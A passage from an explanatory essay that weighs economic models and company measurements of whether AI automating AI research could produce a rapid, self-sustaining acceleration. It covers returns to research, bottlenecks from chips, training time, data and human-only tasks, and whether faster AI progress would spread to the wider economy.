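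Applying the underlying equation to an explosion is also questionable, because economists developed it for whole economies, in which the number of researchers and productivity grow by a few per cent a year. Ho and Whitfill note that the equation puts no limit on how many people can usefully work in parallel, so it implies that an enormous workforce would make almost unlimited progress at once. In reality, researchers have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

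### A tenfold pace within 18 months

Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's estimates for the three fields to calculate how quickly AI progress might accelerate after full automation. In their equation, software quality A grows at a rate proportional to

A^(λ − β)

λ measures how strongly additional research labour speeds up progress, and β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. The returns to research, r, are λ divided by β. Across the three fields, λ averages 1.40 and β averages 1.01, so r is about 1.4.

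Each time software quality doubles, its growth rate is multiplied by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76 per cent as long. After about eight and a half doublings, progress is ten times as fast as at the start, and what would have taken a year at the starting pace takes about five weeks. Chan and colleagues assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the current pace, and find that nine doublings would take about 17 months.

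This result holds only if the returns to research stay at the estimated level throughout and no other bottleneck, such as a shortage of chips or data, appears. The 17 months are counted from when machines do all of AI research, rather than from today.

The calculation is conservative in one respect, because it starts at the current pace of progress and leaves out any immediate jump from adding millions of researchers. If the first doubling took one month instead of 4.5, as Forethought thinks possible, the tenfold increase would arrive in about four months, although it would be measured from a starting pace already much higher than today's.

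The λ of 1.40, on the other hand, is generous, since it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast. That is hard to reconcile with the first friction on Chan and colleagues' own list, that additional researchers duplicate each other's work. Tadepalli's model doesn't allow λ to exceed 1. If r stayed the same, the tenfold increase would take about 23 months with a λ of 1 and about 32 months with a λ of 0.7. Duplicated effort would therefore only delay the acceleration, whereas with an r below 1, progress would never reach the tenfold pace.

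### From AI research to other work

Even a tenfold speedup in AI progress would satisfy only the first three premises. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help AI improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. In their model, the loop needs only the narrow abilities, so algorithmic progress could accelerate without economic growth accelerating. For example, a system might become excellent at rewriting training code but improve little at calming frightened patients, for which there is much less data.

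The fourth premise rests on the hope that millions of excellent AI researchers would find ways to learn such tasks from less data, or to collect the data they need. Karnofsky's PASTA would start with an advantage because by definition it can already do research in medicine, energy and robotics, but it would be harder to build than a system that can only do AI research.

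## Bottlenecks inside AI research

The weakest-link argument applies inside AI research even if nothing outside the field holds it back. An AI system could speed up the research without skills that only other jobs need, such as calming a frightened patient, but the research itself consists of tasks that depend on one another. Researchers have to think of an idea, write the code, get time on the chips, wait for the experiment to finish and decide whether to believe the result. A company whose AI wrote code instantly might just end up with a longer queue for its chips.

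### How much of the work AI must take over

Benjamin Jones (2025) calculates in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* how much faster a research project with a fixed budget would progress if AI took over some of its tasks. The speedup depends on the share of tasks AI can do, how productive it is at them, and the elasticity of substitution (σ) between tasks. In his main example, σ is 0.5 and a third of the budget pays for equipment and other non-labour costs. If the existing machines became infinitely productive at what they already do, progress would be only 2.25 times as fast. If AI could do only half of the machines' work, because the rest needed equipment like microscopes and particle accelerators, the figure would be 1.44.

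The gains are much larger when AI takes over work that people do now. The table shows the upper limit on the pace of progress, relative to today's, when machines are infinitely productive at all their tasks. The limits are calculated from Jones's formula for three values of σ.

| Human research tasks that AI takes over | σ = 0 (minimum rule) | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 times | 1.8 times | 2.25 times |
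| 25% | 2 times | 2.7 times | 4 times |
| 50% | 3 times | 4.8 times | 9 times |
| 90% | 15 times | 48 times | 225 times |

Jones uses a tenfold speed-up as his standard for transformative AI, because growth became roughly 10 to 20 times as fast with the industrial revolution. By his formula, AI must take over about half of the human research tasks to reach that standard if σ is 0.5, 70 per cent if σ is 0.3, and 85 per cent under the minimum rule. These shares assume that AI has unlimited abilities at the tasks it takes over. With σ at 0.5, AI would need to take over about 60 per cent of the tasks if machines became 100 times as productive, and about 80 per cent if they became 10 times as productive.

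Even the highest of these shares is some way short of nearly all tasks. The limits are generous because the laboratory spends the money it saves on the tasks left to people, as workers moved to the remaining tasks in Erdil and Besiroglu's formula. Jones assumes the laboratory can hire people for these tasks at today's wages. That is reasonable for one laboratory, but less so if every AI company automated everything except choosing research directions and then competed for the few people who are good at it.

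The evidence for a σ of 0.5 is also indirect. It comes mainly from a 2019 study in which Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor compared research teams in hundreds of scientific and technical fields. They varied the people on the teams, not the machines. Jones expects the effect of AI to differ greatly between fields. In pure mathematics or software design, where thinking is nearly all the work, extremely capable AI might speed up progress enormously. In drug development or particle physics, experiments would limit the speedup. AI research has features of both, since its product is software but its experiments can occupy thousands of chips.

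These figures describe only the initial speed-up. They leave out the loop in which faster AI research improves the AI that does the research.

### Two conditions for an explosion

Tadepalli's model adds that loop. A company has a fixed number of researchers, L, and a fixed stock of chips for running AI. Its AI technology has a level A, and raising that level helps research in two ways. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, written α. Efficiency is how much research output AI produces per unit of computing on those tasks. Five numbers describe how the loop works:

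- η is the percentage by which efficiency rises when A rises by 1 per cent.
- μ is the percentage by which the share of tasks that only people can do (1 − α) falls when A rises by 1 per cent.
- λ, as before, measures how strongly additional research speeds up progress. Here it is at most 1.
- β, as before, measures how quickly improvements get harder to find.
- σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks, which Tadepalli assumes is below 1.

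A software intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps speeding up with no additional people or chips, requires both of these conditions:

r_E = λη/β > 1

r_C = λμ/((1 − σ)β) > 1

The first, the efficiency returns, is the returns to research (r) for the supply of AI research labour. The second, the capability returns, is r for the ceiling that human-only tasks place on research. That ceiling is L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ)), Erdil and Besiroglu's formula with human researchers as the input that moves to the remaining tasks.

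A company with 1,000 human researchers illustrates why both conditions are necessary. The table uses Tadepalli's formula with σ = 0.5 and gives total research output as the number of people who would produce the same amount without AI.

| AI labour, in researchers | AI can do 50% of tasks | AI can do 90% | AI can do 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 10,000 | 3,600 | 11,000 | 11,000 |
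| 1,000,000 | 4,000 | 93,000 | 926,000 |

In the first row, AI learns to do almost everything but gets no cheaper to run. Output stays at 2,000 because the company only spreads the same amount of AI labour over more tasks. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth because they add researchers. In the first column, AI labour grows a thousandfold, but output only doubles because 1,000 people still have to do half the tasks. Output becomes very large only when AI can do more tasks and also gets cheaper to run.

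An explosion doesn't require full automation in this model, because as A rises, the human-only share shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. With σ at 0.5, the ceiling rises a hundredfold each time that share falls tenfold, so the ceiling doesn't ever have to stop the acceleration.

However, the model doesn't allow for a task that will always need a person. If people permanently kept 3 per cent of research tasks, the ceiling would stop rising and the acceleration would eventually end, though this might happen very late. With σ at 0.61, Tadepalli's central value, 1,000 people doing 3 per cent of the tasks could support as much research as 8 million people without AI. With σ at 0.3, the limit would be the research of about 150,000 people.

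### From time horizons to an automated share

To find out whether the capability condition holds, Tadepalli needs to know how fast the human-only share of AI research tasks is shrinking. No public list shows which of these tasks AI can do, so he uses METR's time horizon instead. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system completes 50% of the time. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023.

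He converts this trend into a share of tasks in two steps. First, he assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer. He then estimates how researchers' working hours divide between short and long tasks, using a curve on which the share of hours spent on tasks above a given length falls by the same proportion each time that length doubles. His central estimate of the exponent, k, is 1.31, so each time the time horizon doubles, AI automates 1 − 2^(−1.31), or about 60 per cent, of the remaining work. For example, if tasks of more than eight hours made up 40 per cent of working hours, tasks of more than 16 hours would make up about 16 per cent.

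The first step of Tadepalli's argument conflicts with AI's uneven capabilities. A model that can write code for ten hours may fail at counting mugs. It may also fail at short, awkward research tasks, such as noticing that a graph looks suspicious. If many of the last human tasks are short, longer time horizons will not eliminate them as fast as Tadepalli assumes.

The second step rests on little data. METR has timed people on 96 suitable tasks, of which only 15 took more than four hours and none more than 18.5. Tadepalli had to leave out most of the longest tasks in METR's collection because METR had only estimated their length. This probably makes long tasks look rarer than they are, which would overstate how much work each doubling automates. Even within the sample, tasks longer than four hours account for 74 per cent of the working time and tasks longer than eight hours for 37 per cent,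 so doubling from four to eight hours would automate half of the remaining work instead of 60 per cent.

Fitting the curve to all tasks above one hour lowers k to 0.52, so each doubling automates only about 30 per cent. Data from real software projects give a k of 1.87, so each doubling automates about 73 per cent, but METR had asked those developers to submit jobs of no more than two hours. METR's own tasks are also scored automatically, have a clear scope and require little outside context. Choosing a research direction has none of these features, and it might take a year to find out whether the choice was right.

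Anthropic's records allow a rough check of Tadepalli's figures. According to Chan and colleagues, the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI did with only high-level supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. The rest of the work thus fell from 99 to 74 per cent of the total, a drop of about a quarter in five months. Tadepalli's central figures would imply a drop of about 65 per cent if time horizons kept growing at the earlier rate. Putting the slower observed rate into his formula would reduce the capability returns to just under 1. However, Anthropic's figure counts what AI actually does, which may lag behind what it could do, and two readings from one company are weak evidence.

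### Where the two conditions stand

Tadepalli estimates r_E by comparing growth in the efficiency of AI on fixed tasks with growth in research staff at leading companies. Efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year, and he puts staff growth at about 2.4-fold a year. The ratio of these growth rates, measured in logarithms, gives an r_E of 1.07.

For capability, he counts only the 46 per cent of time-horizon growth that he attributes to better software, because a software-driven explosion would have to happen without additional chips. With σ at 0.61, this gives an r_C of 3.45. Each doubling of research effort reduces the human-only share by about 60 per cent and raises the ceiling on research about elevenfold.

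The capability condition therefore has a lot of room for error. At Tadepalli's other central values, it would hold even if each doubling of the time horizon automated only 23 per cent of the remaining work. It could still fail if k and σ were both low. With k at 0.52 and σ at 0.3, which is the σ Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy, r_C would be about 0.77. No one has estimated σ between AI research tasks, and Tadepalli takes his value from Epoch AI's GATE model.

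The efficiency condition is only just met, and cutting r_E by 7 per cent would end the explosion in the model. Estimates of efficiency growth also differ more than those of any other input. Tadepalli combines four estimates and gives half the weight to one based on falling prices for running models of a fixed quality, which alone would put r_E at about 1.36. The lowest estimate comes from researchers who retrained old model designs with and without later innovations. They found that most of the efficiency gains between 2012 and 2023 depended on training with ever more computing power, and that gains independent of scale were only 2.6-fold over the whole period. That estimate alone would put r_E at about 0.1.

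Tadepalli's simulations, which use 200,000 random combinations of plausible inputs, also show which condition fails when no explosion occurs:

| Conditions that hold | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both | 49% |
| Capability only | 37% |
| Efficiency only | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

The 49 per cent figure is the share of draws from ranges he chose to cover the published evidence. He stresses that it is not the probability of an explosion, and he considers the data too noisy to support a precise probability. He is more confident that efficiency is the tighter limit, because it was the lower of the two returns in 80 per cent of the draws.

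If he is right, the cost of running enough AI researchers is more likely to stop an explosion than the tasks left to people, which the weakest-link view emphasises. That conclusion depends on the doubtful conversion from time horizons to tasks. The model could also understate what AI might achieve, because an AI that chose research directions better than any person would count only as a more efficient worker.

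### Chips for experiments

The chips in Tadepalli's model only run AI researchers. AI companies also need chips to train new models and test ideas, and a chip running an AI researcher can't run an experiment at the same time. If experiments are an essential input, both of his conditions could hold without an explosion.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, start from an AI that can fully replace human researchers, so no human task is left to slow it down. The important number is then the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power for experiments, which is a different σ from the one between tasks. If this elasticity is above 1, AI researchers can make up for scarce chips, perhaps by designing experiments more carefully, and whether an explosion happens depends on the returns to research. If it is below 1, the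 supply of chips caps research effort however many AI researchers there are.

Progress could then accelerate only if improvements became so much easier to find over time that a fixed number of human researchers could produce an intelligence explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible.

They estimate σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compare research computing per employee with the ratio of wages to the price of computing. A company that can easily replace staff with experiments should use far more computing per employee when computing gets cheaper. Their estimate is 2.58, which makes labour and computing strong substitutes.

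Whitfill and Wu then measure computing by how many experiments a company could afford at close to the size of the largest training run. An experiment on a tiny model may not show what works in a huge one, so tests may have to grow along with the largest runs. With this measure, σ is −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero gives the minimum rule, under which extra labour is useless without more experiments.

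The result reverses because the two prices moved in opposite directions relative to wages. A unit of computing became much cheaper, yet companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on computing, so they were evidently buying a lot more of it in place of labour. But training runs grew so quickly that the price of one experiment near the largest scale rose faster than wages. If companies still spent a growing share on such experiments, they must have been unable to replace them with staff.

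| Data used | σ, counting units of computing | σ, counting large experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of computing prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on how much computing went into research, so they assumed it was always a third of what went into training. They took this ratio from a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024 and applied it to all four companies in every year. This assumption holds constant the number of large experiments a company can run, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate is also less secure than they suggest. They describe all their checks as qualitatively similar, but one gives 0.89, which is on the opposite side of 1 from the first estimate, though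 too close to 1 to distinguish the two cases.

The disagreement is mainly about whether small experiments can predict what will work at large scale. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales, but may learn little from such tests as the largest models keep growing. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, learning from tests a thousandth of the full size would allow a thousand times as many useful experiments, but that number would still be fixed, so this alone would not remove the bottleneck. More efficient training doesn't help either, because it benefits the experiments and the largest run equally. The limit would keep easing only if AI researchers kept getting better at learning from small tests.

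How much limited computing power slows AI research probably depends on the kind of improvement. An engineer can test a faster way of running an existing model on a few chips and see the saving at once. A new design that shows its advantage only in very large models needs large experiments, and a million AI researchers would have to share the few that the company could afford. An AI company might therefore make its models much cheaper to run but develop fundamentally better ones far more slowly.

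### Training time and data

Some steps in AI research take a long time even with plenty of chips. Chan and colleagues note that training a leading model can take three months or more. In their calculation, progress becomes ten times as fast within about 17 months, with the time needed to double software quality falling from 4.5 months for the first doubling to about 2.6 for the third. If every doubling needed a new three-month training run, none could take less than three months. The nine doublings would then take about 29 months instead of 17, and progress would never be more than 1.5 times as fast as at the start.

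This example is deliberately pessimistic, because a single new model can contain several doublings' worth of improvements, and some improvements, such as better code for running a model, need no retraining. Chan and colleagues mention two other ways around the problem. Companies can keep improving a model after its main training run, and more efficient methods let them reach the same ability with less training. Nobody knows how far either approach can go.

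Experiments that depend on earlier results also take time, however many AI researchers there are. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* treats such limits as a possible source of delay, which is a weaker claim than saying they would prevent an explosion.

Data is a less certain limit. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace of progress. A shortage would matter less where a computer can check the results, as in coding and much of AI research, because models can learn from their own attempts. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that most algorithmic improvements let models learn more from the same data. If so, better algorithms would ease the shortages of both data and chips.

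### Outrunning the bottlenecks

Whether people's remaining tasks stop the acceleration depends on how quickly AI takes them over. Tadepalli's capability condition gives a minimum speed. Every time cumulative research effort doubles, the share of tasks that only people can do must fall by more than

1 − 2^(−(1 − σ))

For an explosion to occur, each doubling of research effort must automate more than a certain share of the tasks that only people can still do. That share is about 24 per cent if σ is 0.61, 38 per cent if σ is 0.3, and half if σ is 0. For example, if only people can do 20 per cent of the tasks, the next doubling must bring that figure below about 15 per cent when σ is 0.61, or below 10 per cent when σ is 0. Automation must therefore be faster when tasks are stronger complements, but an explosion is still possible.

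Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek reach a similar conclusion in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, using a model in which hardware can improve as well as software. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over tasks fast enough. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5 per cent of research in other sectors leads within six years to a singularity, the point at which the equations give infinite output.

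The simulation assumes full automation of software research, so it doesn't show that AI will master that field's hardest tasks. But a chip shortage looks less permanent when hardware progress is included. AI that helped design better chips would make experiments cheaper, and higher output would pay for more of them. These effects would be much slower than improvements in software, so progress at a company short of chips for experiments could stall for several years before the new hardware arrived.

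## How far AI has sped up AI research so far

AI companies already use AI in much of their research, so if the critical-capability view is right, an acceleration may soon be measurable. The view predicts that each improvement in AI will speed up research enough to bring the next one sooner, even with the same researchers and chips. Faster research alone would not confirm this. Better computer chips power better chip-design tools, as Chan and colleagues note, and that loop has run for decades without explosive progress.

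### A threshold of 15 per cent per point

Cunningham and colleagues turn this prediction into a test. They measure AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Opus 4.7. The test multiplies three numbers, and the loop sustains itself if the result is above 1:

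- The returns to research (r), which they set at 1.
- The effect of efficiency on the ECI, which they set at 6.5. Scores rise by about 6.5 points each time the computing used for training grows 2.7-fold, and they assume that more efficient software helps as much as more computing.
- The effect of one more ECI point on research productivity, which nobody has measured.

The third number must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent per point. At that level, one more point brings 15 per cent more research, which makes software about 15 per cent more efficient and so adds roughly another point. Below it, each round of improvement is smaller than the last. This figure combines AI becoming cheaper to run with AI learning new tasks, which Tadepalli treats as two separate conditions.

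Cunningham and colleagues estimate the productivity gain per point by comparing two dates. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not established that AI made engineers any faster. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff said in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than 3.7 Sonnet, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent per point, compounded. At 15 per cent per point, the gain would have been more than ninefold.

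The fourfold figure is probably much too high, as Cunningham and colleagues say. Technical workers whom METR surveyed in 2026 reported productivity gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2 to 4 per cent per point over 16 points. Research needs chips as well as people, so the gain in research should be smaller still.

The threshold is at least as uncertain as the estimate, because the value of r is uncertain. The table shows the threshold for each of the other estimates of efficiency growth that Cunningham and colleagues cite, assuming that research effort still grows threefold a year.

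| Yearly growth in software efficiency | Required gain in research productivity per ECI point |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18% |
| 3-fold (their choice) | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 13% |
| 10-fold | 7% |

If the tenfold estimate were right, a gain of 9 per cent per point would already be enough. But the threshold could be higher if research effort is growing faster than estimated. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort is growing faster than threefold and efficiency is not, returns are below 1 and the threshold is above 15 per cent.

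The 9 per cent is also an average over all 16 points, but the test depends on the gain from the latest model. Suppose the first eight points made research 1.3 times as productive and all 16 made it four times as productive. Each of the last eight points would then have raised productivity by about 15 per cent, right at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising, because going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

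A second estimate, which can be put together from Cunningham and colleagues' paper, makes the threshold look further away. If companies spend efficiently, the gain per point equals the share of research spending that goes on running AI, multiplied by a number between 0.15 and 0.3 for how far a better model can replace more copies of a worse one. For the gain to reach 0.15, a company would have to spend at least half its research budget on running AI. At a tenth of the budget, each point would be worth only 1.5 to 3 per cent. But the range of 0.15 to 0.3 comes from work published in 2023, and outsiders have almost no data on the spending share, which Cunningham and colleagues assume is still low.

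### Anthropic's measurements

Anthropic's own figures range from dramatic to modest, depending on what they count.

| Measure | Latest figure |
|---|---|
| Approved code that AI wrote, May 2026 | Over 80% |
| Lines of code merged per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | About 8 times |
| Staff's own estimate of their productivity gain, April 2026 | About 4 times |
| AI research and development that Claude "leads", August 2026 | 26% |
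| Speed of research compared with having no AI, August 2026 | Faster, but less than 2 times |

The 26 per cent comes from the R&D Automation Index, a prototype that Anthropic introduced in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Its scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where no person is involved. At AL4, the "leads" level, AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, less than 1 per cent of the work was at that level in February. By August more than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above, which includes work that AI does under close human direction, and none was at AL5.

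Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to do the rating. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI's work, and that no standard method exists. Rating error alone probably doesn't explain a rise from under 1 to 26 per cent. But the index measures who does the work, and AI could lead a quarter of it without making the work as a whole much faster.

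The last row of the table is the closest to the evidence required to test the critical-capability view. Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 said AI had made the company's research significantly faster, but Anthropic did not believe it was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). If each point raises research productivity by 15 per cent, productivity doubles every five points. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, but the company does not yet claim one doubling.

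That judgement is also Anthropic's own, and METR (2026) has criticised how the company reaches such conclusions. METR reviewed the research section of an earlier Risk Report, from February, and found that its staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the framing and questions were poor, and METR's previous research had shown that people struggle to give calibrated answers to such surveys.

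Even accurate survey answers would have to be converted into a speed of progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is very sceptical of this. Its author guesses that progress would double if everyone at the company worked about five times as fast, and thinks a 40-fold gain would do far more than double it. If progress followed a simple power law fitted to that guess, a true fourfold gain would make it about 1.8 times as fast, which is just within Anthropic's "less than twice". Spread over 16 ECI points, that is about 4 per cent per point, less than half of Cunningham and colleagues' figure.

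### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition does not include choosing the tasks, and people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. OpenAI expected overall progress to grow more slowly than its measures of research activity.

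The intern also needed at least one human intervention on more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). OpenAI's research staff ran 3.1 hours of agent work for every hour of human work, but agents rarely did high-level planning.

OpenAI updated its figures on 18 November in a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. Between March and October, the share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23 to 46 per cent for two- to four-hour tasks and from 13 to 35 per cent for four- to eight-hour tasks. Some of the rise may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate, a caveat in the report that Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) repeats. A researcher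 who has learned what agents are good at will get more successes from the same model.

Success also varied greatly with the type of task. Agents completed 79 per cent of training-run monitoring tasks but failed at 75 per cent of coding tasks for the systems that run finished models, as Udinmwen reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (2026). This failure rate is surprising because Cunningham and colleagues expected AI to be especially useful for making models run faster.

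Researchers still credited people with most of the important ideas. Staff on the main stage of training for GPT-6 Astra attributed every central idea to a person. Infobae reports that some of them had developed ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited it with key insights, and another had an idea that worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Staff working on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still named only human ideas.

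OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents. The median answer, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, was 40 per cent of their team or 30 per cent of its computing. If 60 people with agents can do as much as 100 without them, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. The choice was hypothetical and the respondents like their tools, but this may be a better measure than asking for a multiple directly, because they had to weigh agents against something whose value they know. The result is much closer to METR's survey than to Anthropic's fourfold gain.

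### Why so much AI-written code speeds up research so little

In computer science, Amdahl's law describes how the slower parts of a process limit the speed of the whole. If a team spends 40 per cent of its time on code, even instant coding would make it only about 1.7 times as fast. An eightfold rise in code per engineer is therefore compatible with research that is less than twice as fast.

Anthropic has run into this limit. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the constraint as Claude wrote more of the code. The same thing happened at the software company that He and colleagues studied, which responded by letting AI do more of the reviewing. An AI company can do that too, but it has more reason to be careful, because a hidden fault in training code could spoil an expensive run.

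Much of the additional code may also have little value. An author at Redwood Research guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 per cent of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of low-value code. For example, an engineer might now ask AI to chart every experiment, which would not have been worth an afternoon's work before. The code for those charts counts as AI-written, and the charts may be useful, but they save no time on work the engineer was already doing. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog similarly objected to any measure of the share of work that AI does, because having AI changes what work a company chooses to do.

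### The pace of AI progress

If AI were greatly accelerating AI research, models should be improving faster. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) began rising 90 per cent faster in April 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. But this was well before agents did much research, and Epoch AI notes that it roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

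Growth since then has been much steadier. According to the same Russian report, OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI estimates a rise of 14 points a year since late 2024. The two figures cover different periods and come from different versions of the index, so the difference between them may not be meaningful.

Cunningham and colleagues' numbers give a rough idea of how large an acceleration would show up in the index. A threefold yearly gain in software efficiency adds about 7 points a year, and the four- to fivefold yearly growth in training computing adds another 9 or 10, for a total close to the observed pace. If AI doubled the rate of software progress, models would gain about 7 more points a year, roughly three times the gap between the two estimates. So there is no sign of a doubling in the index, but a gain of 20 or 30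 per cent could easily be missed, and faster research takes months to appear in a finished model.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, looked like an exception. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes Anthropic's own ECI estimates, which put the model about 8 points ahead of one released two months earlier. If the trend changed with Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's pace rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. If it changed one model later, with Opus 4.6, the pace rose from 15.7 to 67.4. The estimate of the new pace depends almost entirely on a single jump, since moving the starting point by one model more than doubles it.

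Leaked information suggested that Mythos Preview was larger than the Opus models. If so, the jump may reflect an unusually big training run, and later models would return to a slower pace. The writer Ramez Naam questioned the size of the jump after converting the model's score to Epoch AI's public scale, with help from Claude, and getting a less impressive result. *Over eight months of progress in two* does not verify his conversion and notes that at least one score in his graph doesn't match the public figure. His doubt is still reasonable because a company may optimise more for the benchmarks it uses internally.

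Outside tests also suggest that a high ECI score overstates how much a model helps with research. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee. The six included GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, which top the index, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra, whose study Cunningham and colleagues cite, studied four attempts at autonomous research and found weaknesses in both choosing what to do and doing it.

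### Telling a bottleneck from a strengthening loop

Code, agents and experiments would all increase whether the loop is gaining strength or running into a bottleneck. But each additional ECI point will raise productivity by more than the one before if the loop is gaining strength, and by less if human tasks or scarce chips limit research.

Cunningham and colleagues want companies to measure this with a randomised trial. A company could give some teams its newest model and others the previous one, keep staff and chips equal, and time how long each team takes to make training more efficient by a set amount. Repeating the trial with each new model would show whether the gain per point was approaching 15 per cent. A serious drawback is that the company would have to withhold its best tool from some of its researchers.

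Easier measurements would help locate a bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or twice both. If more researchers would help little without more computing power, chips are the constraint. They also want companies to publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI. The use of AI is growing quickly at OpenAI, where the median researcher used about $2,400 of agent work a day in October, at the company's list prices, up from a little over $600 in mid-August.

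Growth in software efficiency would be the most direct evidence. OpenAI reports that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026. If that number kept rising while efficiency still only tripled each year, the extra experiments would be running into diminishing returns or some other constraint. If efficiency began to grow faster without a matching rise in staff and chips, the case for a self-sustaining acceleration would be much stronger. Public estimates currently can't settle this, partly because outsiders don't know how much computing power companies used to train recent models. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report such figures.

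Waiting for full automation as the warning sign would be a mistake, because AI research could accelerate substantially before then. METR criticised Anthropic's February report for overlooking this possibility. Under Cunningham and colleagues' test, the loop could sustain itself while people still supervised every project, as long as each new model sped those people up enough. In that case, Anthropic's index could still show no work at AL5.

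## Whether faster AI progress would reach the rest of the economy

Even if AI research began to speed itself up, the economy would grow faster only if the argument's fourth premise holds and the resulting systems can master the work still left to people, such as nursing, construction and running laboratory experiments.

Ege Erdil, Besiroglu's co-author on explosive growth, doubts that research will be the main source of that growth. In 2025, he and Matthew Barnett argued in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that AI will raise output mainly by doing ordinary jobs in every industry. They expect growth to eventually become perhaps ten times as fast, but think research will account for little of the increase, even once AI can do all research.

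### How much growth comes from research

Erdil and Barnett begin with the growth of US output per hour worked since 1988, which averaged about 1.9 per cent a year.

| Source of growth | Points a year | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Privately funded research | 0.2 | About 10% |
| Publicly funded research | 0.2 | About 10% |
| More capital per worker | About 0.95 | About 50% |
| Everything else, including better management and learning on the job | About 0.55 | About 30% |

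Spending follows a similar pattern, with the United States investing about $5 trillion a year in capital and $1 trillion in private research. Erdil and Barnett estimate that 1 per cent more labour raises output by 0.6 per cent, about five times the effect of 1 per cent more research. On those figures, doubling all labour would raise output by about 52 per cent, compared with about 9 per cent for doubling research.

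The table probably understates the importance of research. Firms buy new machines partly because research has made them worth buying, but the table attributes the resulting growth to capital. In the standard growth model, higher productivity attracts more investment, so output per worker eventually rises about 1.7 times as much as productivity. Research would then account for about 35 per cent of growth instead of 20, which is still a minority. Erdil and Barnett also consider an assumption even more generous to research, that it caused all growth in total factor productivity. Its effect on output would still be only half that of labour.

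Their comparison also assumes that labour and research increase by the same proportion. A company with automated researchers might multiply their number a thousandfold long before robots could double the labour force. On the same figures, a thousandfold increase in research would make output about 2.3 times as large. Nobody has seen research grow that much, and shortages of chips and laboratory equipment would probably shrink the gain. But we can't tell from research's share of growth today what would cause faster growth later.

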